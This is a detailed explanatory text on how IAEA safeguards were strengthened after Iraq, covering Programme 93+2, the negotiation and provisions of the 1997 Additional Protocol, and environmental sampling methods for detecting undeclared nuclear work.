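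On cost, the advisers replied that better detection of hidden plants could replace some routine inspections. For example, inspectors visited spent fuel often, partly because a state might have a secret reprocessing plant. If the agency became good at detecting undeclared reprocessing, it could drop some of these visits. The group asked the Secretariat to work out whether this would save money.

Bakshi questioned whether the problem was large enough to justify the reforms. He said that in 38 years of safeguards, only Iraq had broken its promises and tried to build a bomb, and that it could not have advanced more than "a few inches" without foreign equipment and expertise. He added that many of the suppliers came from the countries most vocal about non-proliferation. His point about suppliers was fair and supports tighter export controls. His count of one case is weaker evidence, because for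 most of those years inspectors had not been looking for undeclared plants.

In late 1993 the Secretariat set up a programme to test the experts' ideas and work out what they would cost and whether they were legal. It was to report within two years, hence the name "Programme 93+2". Hooper led it, with six task officers and staff from the legal and external relations divisions. By February 1994 they had organised the work into seven tasks:

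1. Find out what existing safeguards cost.
2. Assess possible savings.
3. Test environmental monitoring.
4. Work more closely with the national offices that keep each state's nuclear accounts, and consider regional ones.
5. Improve the analysis of information about states' nuclear activities.
6. Train inspectors and other staff in new skills.
7. Combine the results into one proposal.

The fourth task grew into a plan for an "expanded declaration", in which a state would describe its whole nuclear programme as well as its material. For the fifth task, the team began charting every known route to weapons-usable material so analysts would know what signs to look for. French officials complained that collecting data and feeding computers could become an end in itself.

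Environmental monitoring received the most practical testing. Sweden and other countries hosted trials. Rosenthal and colleagues count 12 host countries, while Goldschmidt counts 11 in the IAEA Bulletin. The methods tested included wiping surfaces inside nuclear plants and collecting water, soil and living matter outside them. According to Pellaud, laboratories could work with as little as 10⁻¹⁵ grams of material. Member states also offered trials of closer cooperation with their accounting offices.

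By February 1995 the Secretariat had concluded that sampling at or near a nuclear site could be a powerful way to check for undeclared work there. It reached no conclusion about sampling over long distances, which Britain had doubted from the start. The trials had therefore strengthened the case for closer inspection of known sites, but finding an unknown site remained much harder.

### Completeness becomes part of the job

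The team's combined proposal went to the Board in early 1995, along with a request to confirm the purpose of comprehensive safeguards agreements. In March the Board declared that the system should provide for verifying "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". Verification was meant to give credible assurance that states had not diverted declared material and had no undeclared nuclear activities.

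The governors had affirmed in 1992 that the agreements covered all the material a state ought to declare. The new decision went further by requiring the agency to design its inspections and analysis to look for anything missing from a state's declarations. This reversed earlier practice. Rudolf Rometsch, head of safeguards from 1969 to 1978, recalled at the 1994 symposium that the committee drafting the model agreement had considered a search for clandestine activities "out of the question". His successor, Hans Grümm, met resistance from several states when he raised the issue in 1979. According to the IAEA, he got the term "undeclared facility" into the agency's safeguards glossary only by bypassing those states.

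Rometsch's account suggests that the Board went beyond what everyone had meant in 1971. The Board's reading still fits the broad mandate in paragraph 2 of the model agreement.

The Secretariat had proposed "maximum assurance", but the Board chose "credible assurance" for the final text. No inspectorate can prove that a country contains no hidden plant. Hooper, in the IAEA Bulletin, later compared the task to testing a hypothesis: if analysts have examined all the available information and found no sign of undeclared work, they have no reason to reject the hypothesis that there is none. The value of such a finding depends on how thoroughly analysts have looked and where inspectors could go.

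### Old powers and new law

The March decision approved the programme's "general direction" but none of its specific measures. Governments still disagreed about what the agency could do without their further consent. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading of safeguards agreements. Sudan, speaking for the developing countries, said several measures needed extra legal authority. France, speaking for the European Union, wanted explicit and voluntary commitments from the states concerned.

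One possible shortcut was for the Board or the General Conference to issue a declaration interpreting the existing agreements broadly. The Secretariat advised caution because each agreement was a contract between the agency and a state, so the agency could not decide alone what it meant. States could also voluntarily let inspectors do more, and several had already invited them to go anywhere, but a government could withdraw that permission just when inspectors needed it.

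In May 1995 the Secretariat divided the measures into Part 1, which it could carry out under existing agreements, and Part 2, which needed new legal authority. The table gives the main examples, following the legal analysis that the Secretariat published a year later.

| Type of measure | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the state | Early designs of new plants, closed-down plants, old production records | Nuclear research without nuclear material, all buildings on a nuclear site, makers of specified equipment, mines |
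| Access | Unannounced routine inspections at strategic points | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and some locations elsewhere |
| Environmental sampling | Places that inspectors could already enter | Places opened by the new access rights |
| Practical arrangements | Unattended instruments that send data to headquarters | Simpler approval of inspectors |

The Secretariat's legal basis for sampling was paragraph 74 of the model agreement, which lets inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The field trials also supported the legal case by demonstrating that sampling was feasible.

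In June the Board took note of Blix's plan to start on Part 1 and urged states to cooperate. The Secretariat asked states about plants that had closed before their safeguards agreements took effect, or that they had built but never used, and most of those asked replied. It also sent a questionnaire to 59 states and two regional bodies about the powers and technical abilities of their accounting offices.

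The February plan for Part 2 had asked states to describe commercial, industrial and military activities near their nuclear sites, and nuclear research at universities. By May both requests had been dropped, along with wording about the design and manufacture of weapons. Brazil then objected to the list of equipment makers. Its representative said that one Brazilian installation bought from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become liable to inspection. The Secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers' premises. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this to the earlier expectation that special inspections would be rare, and warn that such assurances make it harder for the agency to use a power when it has good reason to.

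## The Additional Protocol of 1997

The Part 2 measures needed a new agreement with each state. The Secretariat showed the Board a first draft in December 1995, and in June 1996 the Board set up a drafting committee, Committee 24. Rosenthal and colleagues have reconstructed its debates from the official records. Delegates met in four rounds between July 1996 and April 1997, which was quick for a text that gave inspectors access to private factories. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes the speed to the Secretariat's fairly complete draft. On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the committee's text without changes. That text, INFCIRC/540, is the model for every Additional Protocol. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints all 18 articles.

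A state can adopt a protocol only as an addition to its existing safeguards agreement, and the protocol prevails if the two conflict. Signing is voluntary, but a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that signs must accept every measure. The Secretariat was at first willing to let each government choose its own legal form, such as an exchange of letters. The European Union wanted identical terms for everyone, and governments settled on a single instrument. By the end of 2025, protocols were in force with 144 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

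### The expanded declaration

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material. Article 2 of the protocol also requires the state to report related buildings, research, factories, mines and plans.

| What the state reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, specifically authorises, controls or commissions | 180 days after the protocol takes effect, then by 15 May each year |
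| Every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map | Same |
| Scale of any manufacturing or construction listed in Annex I | Same |
| Uranium mines and ore-processing plants | Same |
| Each place with more than 10 tonnes of uranium still too impure for full safeguards | Same |
| Material exempted from safeguards | Same |
| Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Same |
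| Waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, after safeguards on it have ended | 180 days before further processing; changes of location by 15 May |
| Exports of equipment and materials listed in Annex II | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Confirmation of an Annex II import | Within 60 days of the agency's request |
| Private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the more radioactive wastes ("every reasonable effort") | 180 days, then by 15 May each year |
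| Activities near a nuclear site that the agency thinks may be connected with it ("every reasonable effort") | On request, "in a timely fashion" |

This is light work for a country with little or no nuclear material. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA told more than 120 such states that it expected their declarations to be "short and simple".

Had the Additional Protocol applied to Iraq in 1990, Iraq would have had to declare the ore plant at Al Qaim, the concentrate it produced, all the buildings at Tuwaitha and the factory for centrifuge parts. Iraq would presumably have lied, but a false declaration is itself a breach, and analysts can compare it with satellite pictures, trade records and what inspectors see.

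Reporting on uranium mines and impure uranium is less strict than nuclear accountancy. A state reports the capacity of each mine but only a national total for production, unless the agency asks about a particular mine. It does not have to measure impure uranium to accounting standards, and it can leave out any place that holds a tonne or less.

The state also draws the boundary of each "site" when it submits design information for the plant. The definition includes nearby installations that provide essential services, such as waste treatment, but a state could still draw the line to leave a sensitive building just outside. South Africa's abandoned laboratory at Pelindaba stood just beyond the security fence. The state's duty to answer questions about activities near a site partly covers this case, though it is one of the protocol's weaker duties.

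The declaration also does not cover everything needed for a bomb. The protocol's definition of research covers uranium conversion, enrichment, fuel-making, reactors, reprocessing and waste. It leaves out basic science and does not list weapons design or explosives testing. Iraq would have had to report the centre it was building at Al Atheer only if some of the work there fell under another heading.

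### Private research

Governments could easily describe their own laboratories, but many knew little about private ones. Germany told the Board in December 1995 that many companies and scientific bodies planned and paid for nuclear work, mostly without having to register it or get a licence. In committee, Germany and Belgium proposed making the duty to report subject to national law. The Secretariat replied that this would let a state neutralise the protocol by passing a law.

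The solution was to divide the research by who was behind it. A state must report any research it funds, specifically authorises, controls or commissions. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, but only on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that private work on reactor design, fuel fabrication and uranium conversion therefore goes unreported.

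Britain said that "every reasonable effort" had to mean a serious obligation, and the chairman agreed. Mexico found the phrase imprecise and thought it might create loopholes. That worry seems justified, because the agency would find it hard to prove that a government had not tried.

Germany and Brazil also wanted to drop the ten-year plans. The committee kept them but asked only for general plans that the "appropriate authorities" had already approved. States need not report a project that officials are still discussing or that a private company is planning alone.

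### The two equipment lists

Annex I lists manufacturing and construction that a state must declare even if no uranium is involved. According to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the list includes making parts for centrifuges and other enrichment equipment, and producing heavy water and graphite, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. It also includes making transport flasks for spent fuel and building large hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle highly radioactive material. In 1995 the Secretariat assured Brazil that it did not expect to visit manufacturers, but the protocol allows it to do so when a question arises about their declared work.

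A state must report its exports of the equipment and materials listed in Annex II, including what it shipped, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. Importing states only have to confirm a particular shipment if the agency asks. This is a partial return to the trade plan of 1992, in which importers would have reported all their purchases. The agency can now check any reported shipment with both the exporter and the importer, but if an exporter conceals a sale, the buyer has no duty to report it.

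Annex II follows the list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group used in 1997 for items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The protocol leaves out the group's separate list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and industrial uses. DFAT argues that states should also report dual-use trade and the export licences they refuse, since a failed purchase can reveal what a government is looking for. Reporting dual-use goods would give analysts far more information to sift, most of it about innocent trade. But covert programmes have good reason to buy ordinary industrial goods, as Iraq did with the castings for its magnets.

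The Board can amend both annexes on the advice of a group of experts, and a change takes effect four months later without a new negotiation in each country. But by the time of the DFAT paper, about eleven years after the Board approved the protocol, the suppliers' list had gone from its second revision to its ninth while Annex II still matched the 1997 version. A Board committee that might have started an update met from 2005 and lapsed in 2007 with little progress.

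### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls its visits "complementary access" rather than "inspections", the term used in the older agreement. Article 4 lets inspectors visit on three grounds: to assure themselves that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, to resolve a question or inconsistency about the state's declaration, or to confirm that the state has decommissioned an old plant. The ground they need depends on the place.

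| Place | Ground for access | If the state cannot provide access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Assurance that nothing is undeclared | No alternative | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore plants, impure uranium, exempted material and waste | Same | No alternative | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, count and measure nuclear material, read records about it |
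| Decommissioned plants | Confirmation of their status | No alternative | As on a nuclear site |
| Declared research, Annex I factories, confirmed destinations of imports, and places near a site | A question or inconsistency | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records |
| Anywhere else in the country | A question or inconsistency | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means | Take environmental samples; look and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the matter |

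The committee argued longest over the grounds for access. Japan, Brazil, Egypt and others wanted to let inspectors visit a place, even a nuclear site, only to resolve a question or inconsistency. Brazil at one point wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, Greece, Sweden and others replied that inspectors also needed to visit places where nothing yet looked wrong. Iraq had enriched uranium in buildings that inspectors walked past, and no discrepancy in its accounts pointed to those buildings. The United States warned that an agency able to check only known sites would be "fighting the last war".

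A German proposal combined the two positions. Inspectors can visit nuclear sites, and other places where the state has declared nuclear material or ore, without any suspicion, but they need a question or inconsistency to go anywhere else. Governments could accept this division partly because they already regulated the places with nuclear material, while most of the others were in private hands. The committee left out Brazil's word "significant", so a government cannot turn inspectors away by arguing that their question is too minor.

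South Korea wanted to allow sampling at places without nuclear material only if the question justifying it arose from the state's own declaration or an earlier visit. The Secretariat objected that this would rule out published sources, among others, and no other government supported the idea. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that a question can come from any information the agency has, including intelligence from other governments.

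In return for the wider access, Article 4 forbids the agency to verify the declaration "mechanistically or systematically". Many governments thought the Secretariat sometimes carried out routine accounting checks without asking whether they were useful, and they did not want this repeated at hundreds of new locations. The committee never defined either word, and some delegates did not see the difference between them. The most natural reading is that inspectors should not go through a declaration line by line, the way they work through a plant's material balance.

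Germany suggested choosing places to visit by random sampling, but the committee left the choice to the agency's judgement. This lets analysts concentrate on whatever looks odd, but inspectors may never visit some declared buildings, and a state can complain that the agency has singled it out.

### Private property and constitutional rights

Police in most democracies need legal authority to enter private premises, and some governments doubted they could promise foreign inspectors that authority. The Secretariat's first draft allowed for constitutional rules on "proprietary rights or searches and seizures" at places without nuclear material. In January 1997 Germany proposed extending this exception to every location, with support from Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

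More than a dozen states objected. Australia argued that a government could not join a treaty and then use its own laws to escape the obligations. Spain replied that parts of the draft were incompatible with constitutional rules on private property. Britain pointed out that the 1972 model agreement did not mention constitutions and suggested that the phrase "every reasonable effort" could meet the concern here as well. The Secretariat had proposed similar wording, borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

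The preamble of the final text requires the agency to take account of "the rights of individuals", but no article makes access subject to a state's constitution. A state must give access to its nuclear sites without exception. Elsewhere it is excused only if it is "unable" to provide access, so a government that simply prefers not to is in breach. If a state is unable to open a private factory, it must try without delay to satisfy the agency in some other way, for instance by producing the factory's shipping records. If it cannot open a location that the agency has chosen, it can offer an adjacent one, such as the road outside a fence, though samples from there may well be less informative.

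### Notice

The agency must give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place there at two hours' notice, or less in "exceptional circumstances".

The Secretariat had first asked for no notice at all in such cases. One official said it would be unreasonable to make an inspector in a control room wait a day to find out what was behind a door, though some delay might be fair for a locked building that staff seldom used. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed 24 hours for every location. Algeria later asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for 48. Argentina warned that arranging entry to private property might take more than a day. Some of these proposals would have been more restrictive than the old rules, which let the agency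 make part of its routine inspections unannounced.

Field trials helped the Secretariat's case for short notice. In 34 of 35 cases, staff let inspectors who were already at a site into other places there within 15 minutes. Japan eventually accepted notice of less than two hours on the understanding that it would apply to situations like hot pursuit or the kind of danger found in Iraq. The Secretariat also wanted it to cover cases where an inspector sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation. The text does not define the exceptional circumstances that allow such short notice, and the agency decides what qualifies.

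Whether a day's notice is short enough to prevent concealment depends on what the state is hiding. Iraq emptied the camp at Abu Ghraib in three days. According to DFAT, the negotiators believed that a state could not remove the traces of nuclear work in the time available. DFAT is less confident about weapon design, where the evidence might be a document or a computer file.

A state may also have much more than a day's warning. Before asking for access to resolve a question, the agency must normally give the state a chance to explain, and this can take weeks. The agency can skip that step if it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it must still give the state that chance before drawing a conclusion.

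### Managed access and confidentiality

Inspectors who can enter any building on a site will come across information they do not need. Article 7 lets a state request "managed access", under which it agrees with the agency how to protect that information. Staff might cover a machine, for example, or keep a site map on the premises. A state can make the request to stop sensitive nuclear technology from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets.

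Germany pressed for the first of these. It had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep centrifuge technology secret, and considered this one of the most effective measures ever taken against proliferation. An international inspectorate with staff from many countries could undo that secrecy. Germany also wanted to protect all "classified" information, but the Dutch delegate objected that a government could then classify whatever it liked. Australia had proposed adding "national security" but later had doubts because the phrase could be interpreted in different ways, and the committee adopted neither term.

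The state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, but it cannot use managed access to prevent inspectors from giving credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present at that location, or from resolving any question that brought them there. A state that covers a machine may therefore have to find another way to show what the machine does. Greece wanted the text to state that the agency judges which activities are necessary, but the chairman thought this superfluous because everyone already understood it that way.

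States can choose to mark in their declarations the places where they expect to need managed access. Germany, Belgium and South Korea had opposed this provision, but the Secretariat reported that it had worked well in the trials and avoided surprises. Neither the text nor the records show how to agree on managed access arrangements within two hours, and a host could easily spend that time arguing about what to cover.

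Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets that its inspectors learn. The regime must include rules for handling confidential information, confidentiality conditions in staff contracts and procedures for alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically, which gives governments some control over how the agency protects their secrets.

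The protocol also removed some practical obstacles. The older agreement required a state to accept each inspector before the Director General could appoint them, but under Article 11 the appointment stands unless the state objects within three months. States must issue inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. Inspectors may communicate freely with headquarters, including by satellite.

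### Tracing a shipment of centrifuge parts

A hypothetical example shows how these provisions work together. On 10 January, a company ships 1,000 rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside gas centrifuges, to a country that has declared no enrichment research or centrifuge manufacturing. Both the exporting and importing countries have Additional Protocols in force.

The exporting state includes the shipment in its report for the first quarter, which is due by 30 May, and lists a warehouse address as the place of intended use. An analyst in Vienna notices that the buyer's declaration lists no activity that would need rotor tubes. On 1 June the agency asks the importing state to confirm and explain the shipment. The state has until 31 July to confirm it, more than six months after the tubes left the factory.

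Suppose the state confirms the import and explains that a trading company bought the tubes for resale abroad. The warehouse is now a confirmed destination, and the agency can ask to visit it, with 24 hours' written notice, because the explanation does not settle why anyone there wanted centrifuge parts. Inspectors look at the tubes, compare their number with the shipping records, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. If the company keeps other customers' goods there, the state can ask for managed access and cover those goods.

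If the state denies receiving anything, the agency has two contradictory official accounts, which is an inconsistency. It can still go to the warehouse, but now as a location it has chosen itself, where inspectors must begin with environmental samples. Sampling first works better for a hidden enrichment plant than for a store of parts, because new rotor tubes have never touched uranium and clean samples would not show whether they were ever there. The agency could then argue that the samples had not resolved the question and that its inspectors should look inside, but by then someone could have moved the tubes. If analysts feared this from the start, the agency could ask for access without waiting for the state's explanation.

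The owner might also refuse to open the warehouse, and the state might lack the legal power to force entry. The state would then have to find another way to satisfy the agency, perhaps by having the tubes brought to a government building.

The visit could end in several ways:

- The tubes are all there, unused, and the records support the trading company's account. The agency must tell the state what its inspectors did within 60 days, and pass on the results within 30 days of establishing them. Analysts would probably keep watching where the tubes went next.
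- Inspectors find a workshop where engineers are assembling and spinning empty centrifuges. The state should have declared it, so it has broken the protocol. Before 1997 the same workshop would have been legal and unreportable, as Iraq's were.
- The samples contain particles of enriched uranium that the state cannot explain. This points to undeclared nuclear material, a potential breach of the safeguards agreement itself, and the Director General would take the case to the Board.
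- Most of the tubes are missing, or the state refuses any access. The agency has not proved that a secret plant exists, but it cannot give an assurance that there is none. It can ask for a special inspection, and the Board can demand that the state cooperate.

This depends on the exporting state having an Additional Protocol and reporting truthfully. No declaration would include smuggled tubes or any dual-use machine tools and metal for making rotors domestically.

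### Compared with special inspections

Special inspections remain available under the older agreement and in principle allow wider access than the protocol. Inspectors do not have to start by taking samples. DFAT argues that if the agency has strong evidence about a particular place, it can use a special inspection where the protocol's rights are insufficient. Without such evidence, wider access rights would help little, because inspectors would not know where to go.

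Complementary access differs from a special inspection mainly in how it begins. A request for a special inspection openly challenges a government's account, and the dispute can end up before the Board. Complementary access starts with a written notice. The agency does not have to suspect anything to visit a nuclear site, so a visit there implies no accusation. At other places it has to raise a question, though the question may be minor and have an innocent answer.

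Germany told the Board in December 1995 that the existing right to special inspections was an effective tool for hard cases, and that the agency needed a new "safeguards culture" more than new powers. This argument had some merit, since the agency had hardly used special inspections. But they were meant for rare occasions and were poorly suited to checking ordinary doubts. The protocol let the agency look into such doubts while they were still minor. It added little against a government determined to refuse access, because the agency would still have to go to the Board.

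### The nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states may lawfully keep military nuclear material outside safeguards, so searching them for undeclared material would serve no purpose. Other governments still insisted that the five take part, because the protocol would add considerably to an unequal inspection burden they already resented. Companies in Germany and Japan would have to open their research and factories to questions, while competitors in the United States or France might not have to. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that the Board could not have reached a consensus without commitments from the five.

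The five nuclear-weapon states at first wanted the protocol's title to refer only to comprehensive safeguards agreements, which would have excluded them. Russia argued that inspecting the vast number of nuclear plants in these states would be far too expensive. By January 1997 most of the five had decided to accept some of the measures, and the committee's chairman announced that the weapon states and non-weapon states would make their commitments with "a certain degree of parallelism". Under the protocol's foreword, each weapon state chooses the measures that it thinks will help prevent proliferation or make safeguards more efficient. Australia wanted the weapon states to consult the IAEA before choosing, but the chairman dropped the proposal after China and Russia opposed it.

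At the Board meeting in May 1997 each of the five described what it would accept:

- The United States offered the whole protocol, except where information or locations had direct national security significance.
- France and Britain offered measures covering activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states, including complementary access.
- Russia and China made similar offers without complementary access.

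These protocols are useful mostly for what they reveal about other countries. According to DFAT, they give the agency more information about the weapon states' nuclear cooperation with, and transfers to, non-nuclear-weapon states. The weapon states include major suppliers of nuclear technology, so their reports could provide the first clue in a case like that of the rotor tubes.

The protocols took effect in loose parallel, over about nine years. Japan's took effect in December 1999, China's in March 2002, Germany's and France's on the same day in April 2004, Russia's in October 2007 and that of the United States in January 2009.

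India, Pakistan and Cuba, whose older type of safeguards agreement covered only particular items, objected throughout the talks to any suggestion that the protocol might apply to them. The committee kept a sentence inviting such states to adopt whatever measures they were prepared to accept. Cuba brought a protocol into force in 2004 and India in 2014.

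## Environmental sampling

Inspectors may take environmental samples at every kind of place the Additional Protocol opens to them. They collect dust, soil, water or plants, which laboratories test for uranium, plutonium and reactor by-products. Usually an inspector collects dust by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square. The dust can show that someone enriched uranium or handled plutonium in a building, even after the equipment is gone.

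### Why nuclear work leaves traces

Every industrial process loses a little of its material. Fluids under pressure seep past pump and valve seals, and solids give off dust when moved, some of it fine enough to pass through the best filters, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

Uranium hexafluoride, the gas in centrifuge plants, reacts with moisture in the air when it leaks and forms solid particles, which settle in the building or drift outside. Leaks can happen anywhere along the chain of machines, so the particles may contain uranium at every level of enrichment the plant has reached. In a reprocessing plant, operators chop up spent fuel and dissolve it in acid, which releases gases such as krypton, along with traces of plutonium, uranium and fission products (the atoms left when uranium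 splits). A reactor in normal operation releases much less, because metal tubes seal in the fuel.

The particles that interest analysts are often about a micrometre across, roughly 1/350 the width of a printed full stop. People, equipment and air currents carry them out of the process area, so inspectors can often find them in corridors and neighbouring rooms. Washing rarely removes them all. In an IAEA article, Stephan Vogt, head of the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory, compares the problem to cleaning a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains.

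Inspectors can also collect soil, river sediment, pine needles or water, but these samples usually come from some distance away, where the traces are more dilute. David Donohue, who ran the agency's clean laboratory, explains in the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) that the agency concentrated on swipes because its inspectors could enter the buildings. Swipes are also much easier to carry than a kilogram of soil, and the agency can choose a cloth that contains very little uranium.

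### From the wall to the laboratory

An inspector arrives with a sealed kit of cloths, gloves, bags and data sheets. Staff in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, pack the kits in a clean room and check that the cloths carry no uranium or plutonium. The inspector puts on fresh gloves, wipes a surface where dust has settled, such as a ledge or the top of a machine, and seals the cloth inside two bags. The inspector takes several swipe samples from the same spot and personally keeps control of the kit throughout.

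The extra swipes help settle disputes. In 1997 Algeria wanted the Additional Protocol to require three samples each time: one for the agency, one for the state and one as a control in case of contamination or disagreement. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat replied that it already did this. Brazil had wanted states to be able to send someone to follow the analysis, but the Secretariat doubted this was feasible.

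The samples travel to Seibersdorf under seal. Staff there give each one a new number so that the laboratories analysing it do not know which country or plant it came from (Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*). The agency then divides the work between its own laboratory and 16 others around the world. It can send swipes from the same spot to two laboratories and compare the results. It also includes blank cloths and cloths with known amounts of nuclear material to check whether a laboratory reports false traces or misses real ones.

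These precautions came partly from mistakes in Iraq. A scientist from an American national laboratory had unknowingly carried particles from home to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors collected them. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions a building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of natural uranium, and caesium from Chernobyl that analysts had to subtract from their results.

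### Measuring the whole swipe

At Seibersdorf, technicians screen a swipe before anyone opens the bag. A gamma-ray detector, which may run for up to 24 hours, picks up radioactive fission products. X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays make each element emit its own characteristic X-rays, can detect less than a microgram of uranium. The results help staff decide how to handle the sample safely and which measurements to order.

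Bulk analysis measures everything on the cloth together. Chemists burn the cloth to ash, dissolve the ash in acid and add a known amount of a rare isotope as a tracer. They separate the uranium from the plutonium and feed each into a mass spectrometer, which sorts the isotopes with a magnet, as Iraq's separators at Tarmiya did, and counts them. The ratio of the sample's atoms to the tracer's gives the original amount of each element. *Analytical techniques of ultra-trace nuclear materials in the IAEA environmental samples*, by Miyamoto, Esaka and colleagues at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, reports a detection limit for plutonium of two to three femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) in the measured solution.

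The weakness of bulk analysis is that it gives an average. Imagine a swipe with 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90%. The average is

(999 × 0.7% + 1 × 90%) / 1,000 ≈ 0.79%

A good spectrometer would show that the sample is not natural uranium. But the analyst could not tell whether it contained one particle of bomb-grade material or many particles of very slightly enriched uranium, which would be far less alarming.

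### Measuring single particles

Particle analysis avoids the averaging, but requires finding the right particle among many thousands. One way to do this is the fission-track method. Technicians fix particles from the swipe to a sheet of clear plastic and put it in a research reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 and plutonium atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic. Clusters of tracks, visible under a microscope, show which particles to analyse. A technician moves each one to a thin filament, which heats it until it vaporises, and a mass spectrometer counts the isotopes. The method needs a reactor and a lot of skilled work, and Donohue lists it among those the agency could not afford to set up itself.

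Secondary-ion mass spectrometry locates and measures particles in a single operation. A beam of charged atoms scans the surface and knocks atoms off the particles. Some of these atoms come off charged, and the instrument sorts them by mass to make one image from uranium-235 and another from uranium-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. In an example from the IAEA Bulletin, each image covers an area 150 micrometres across. An automated run can cover more than 200 such areas and measure several thousand uranium particles.

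The precision depends mostly on how many atoms of the rarer isotope the instrument counts. The random error is roughly the square root of the count, so counting 100 atoms of uranium-235 gives an error of about 10%, and counting 10,000 gives about 1%. Molecules with nearly the same mass as a uranium atom can also distort the result. The IAEA now uses a "large geometry" version of the instrument, whose bigger magnet separates such close masses better. It typically sends samples for bulk and particle analysis at the same time.

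Analysts can search for plutonium particles with an electron microscope, in which heavy elements appear bright. A search typically takes four to six hours and covers a few square millimetres. The microscope then measures how much uranium, plutonium and americium each particle contains, but not which isotopes.

The Office of Technology Assessment says particle analysis is the more sensitive method, but the IAEA says bulk analysis is. Both are probably right, because bulk analysis can detect a smaller total amount of material spread across the sampling cloth, and particle analysis can detect a single unusual particle among ordinary ones.

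Each measurement takes hours or a day, but results take much longer because samples must first be shipped to a laboratory, held in a queue and chemically prepared. Inspectors began work in Iraq in May 1991 and were still waiting for results on 11 July. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking a government's account afterwards than to deciding what to do during a visit.

### What uranium particles reveal

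Natural uranium has almost the same mixture of isotopes everywhere, so any other mixture means that someone has processed it. The table compares typical particles. The last column is for a particle of ten billion uranium atoms, which is roughly one micrometre across.

| Type of uranium | Uranium-235 | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 | Likely meaning | Uranium-235 atoms in the particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
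| Depleted | 0.3% | 1 to 330 | Waste from enrichment | 30 million |
| Natural | 0.7% | 1 to 140 | Ore, conversion or fuel for some reactors; also ordinary soil | 70 million |
| Low-enriched | 4% | 1 to 24 | Fuel for most power reactors | 400 million |
| Highly enriched | 90% | 9 to 1 | Weapons or some research reactors | 9 billion |

Depleted uranium can be as informative as enriched uranium, because every enrichment plant produces both. It helped to expose Iraq's enrichment work. In their first eight missions of 1991, inspectors collected 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, water and other non-nuclear materials. Laboratories found uranium so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic or laser separation. Uranium from the collector of one Iraqi separator contained 0.06% uranium-235, compared with the roughly 0.3% that commercial plants normally leave.

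Two rarer isotopes add detail. Uranium-236 forms in a reactor when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. If it is found in an enrichment plant, the plant has handled uranium recovered from spent fuel, which suggests that someone also separated plutonium. Uranium-234 makes up about 52 to 54 parts per million of most natural uranium, but some ores contain a little more, which can help identify the source. It can also indicate the enrichment method, because electromagnetic and laser separation affect it differently from uranium-235, while other methods enrich both together.

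A particle's shape and chemistry are also clues. Uranium oxides form different structures at different temperatures, so an expert can sometimes work out which process made a particle by looking at it. Russian laboratories relied heavily on such inspection in the 1990s.

### Dating plutonium

Analysts can use the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 atoms in a sample to estimate when the plutonium was last chemically separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, and the ratio then rises from zero at a known rate.

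In the first year, about 4.7% of the plutonium-241 decays. For every 1,000 atoms at the start, there are then 953 left and 47 atoms of americium, a ratio of almost 0.05. The exact formula also allows for the slow decay of americium-241, which has a half-life of 432 years:

t = ln[1 + R × (λPu − λAm) / λPu] / (λPu − λAm)

Here t is the time since separation, R is the measured ratio, and each λ is a decay constant, equal to the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life. This gives λPu = 0.0484 and λAm = 0.0016 per year.

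- If R is 0.05, then t = ln(1.048) / 0.0468, or about 1.0 year.
- If R is 0.155, then t = ln(1.150) / 0.0468, or about 3.0 years.

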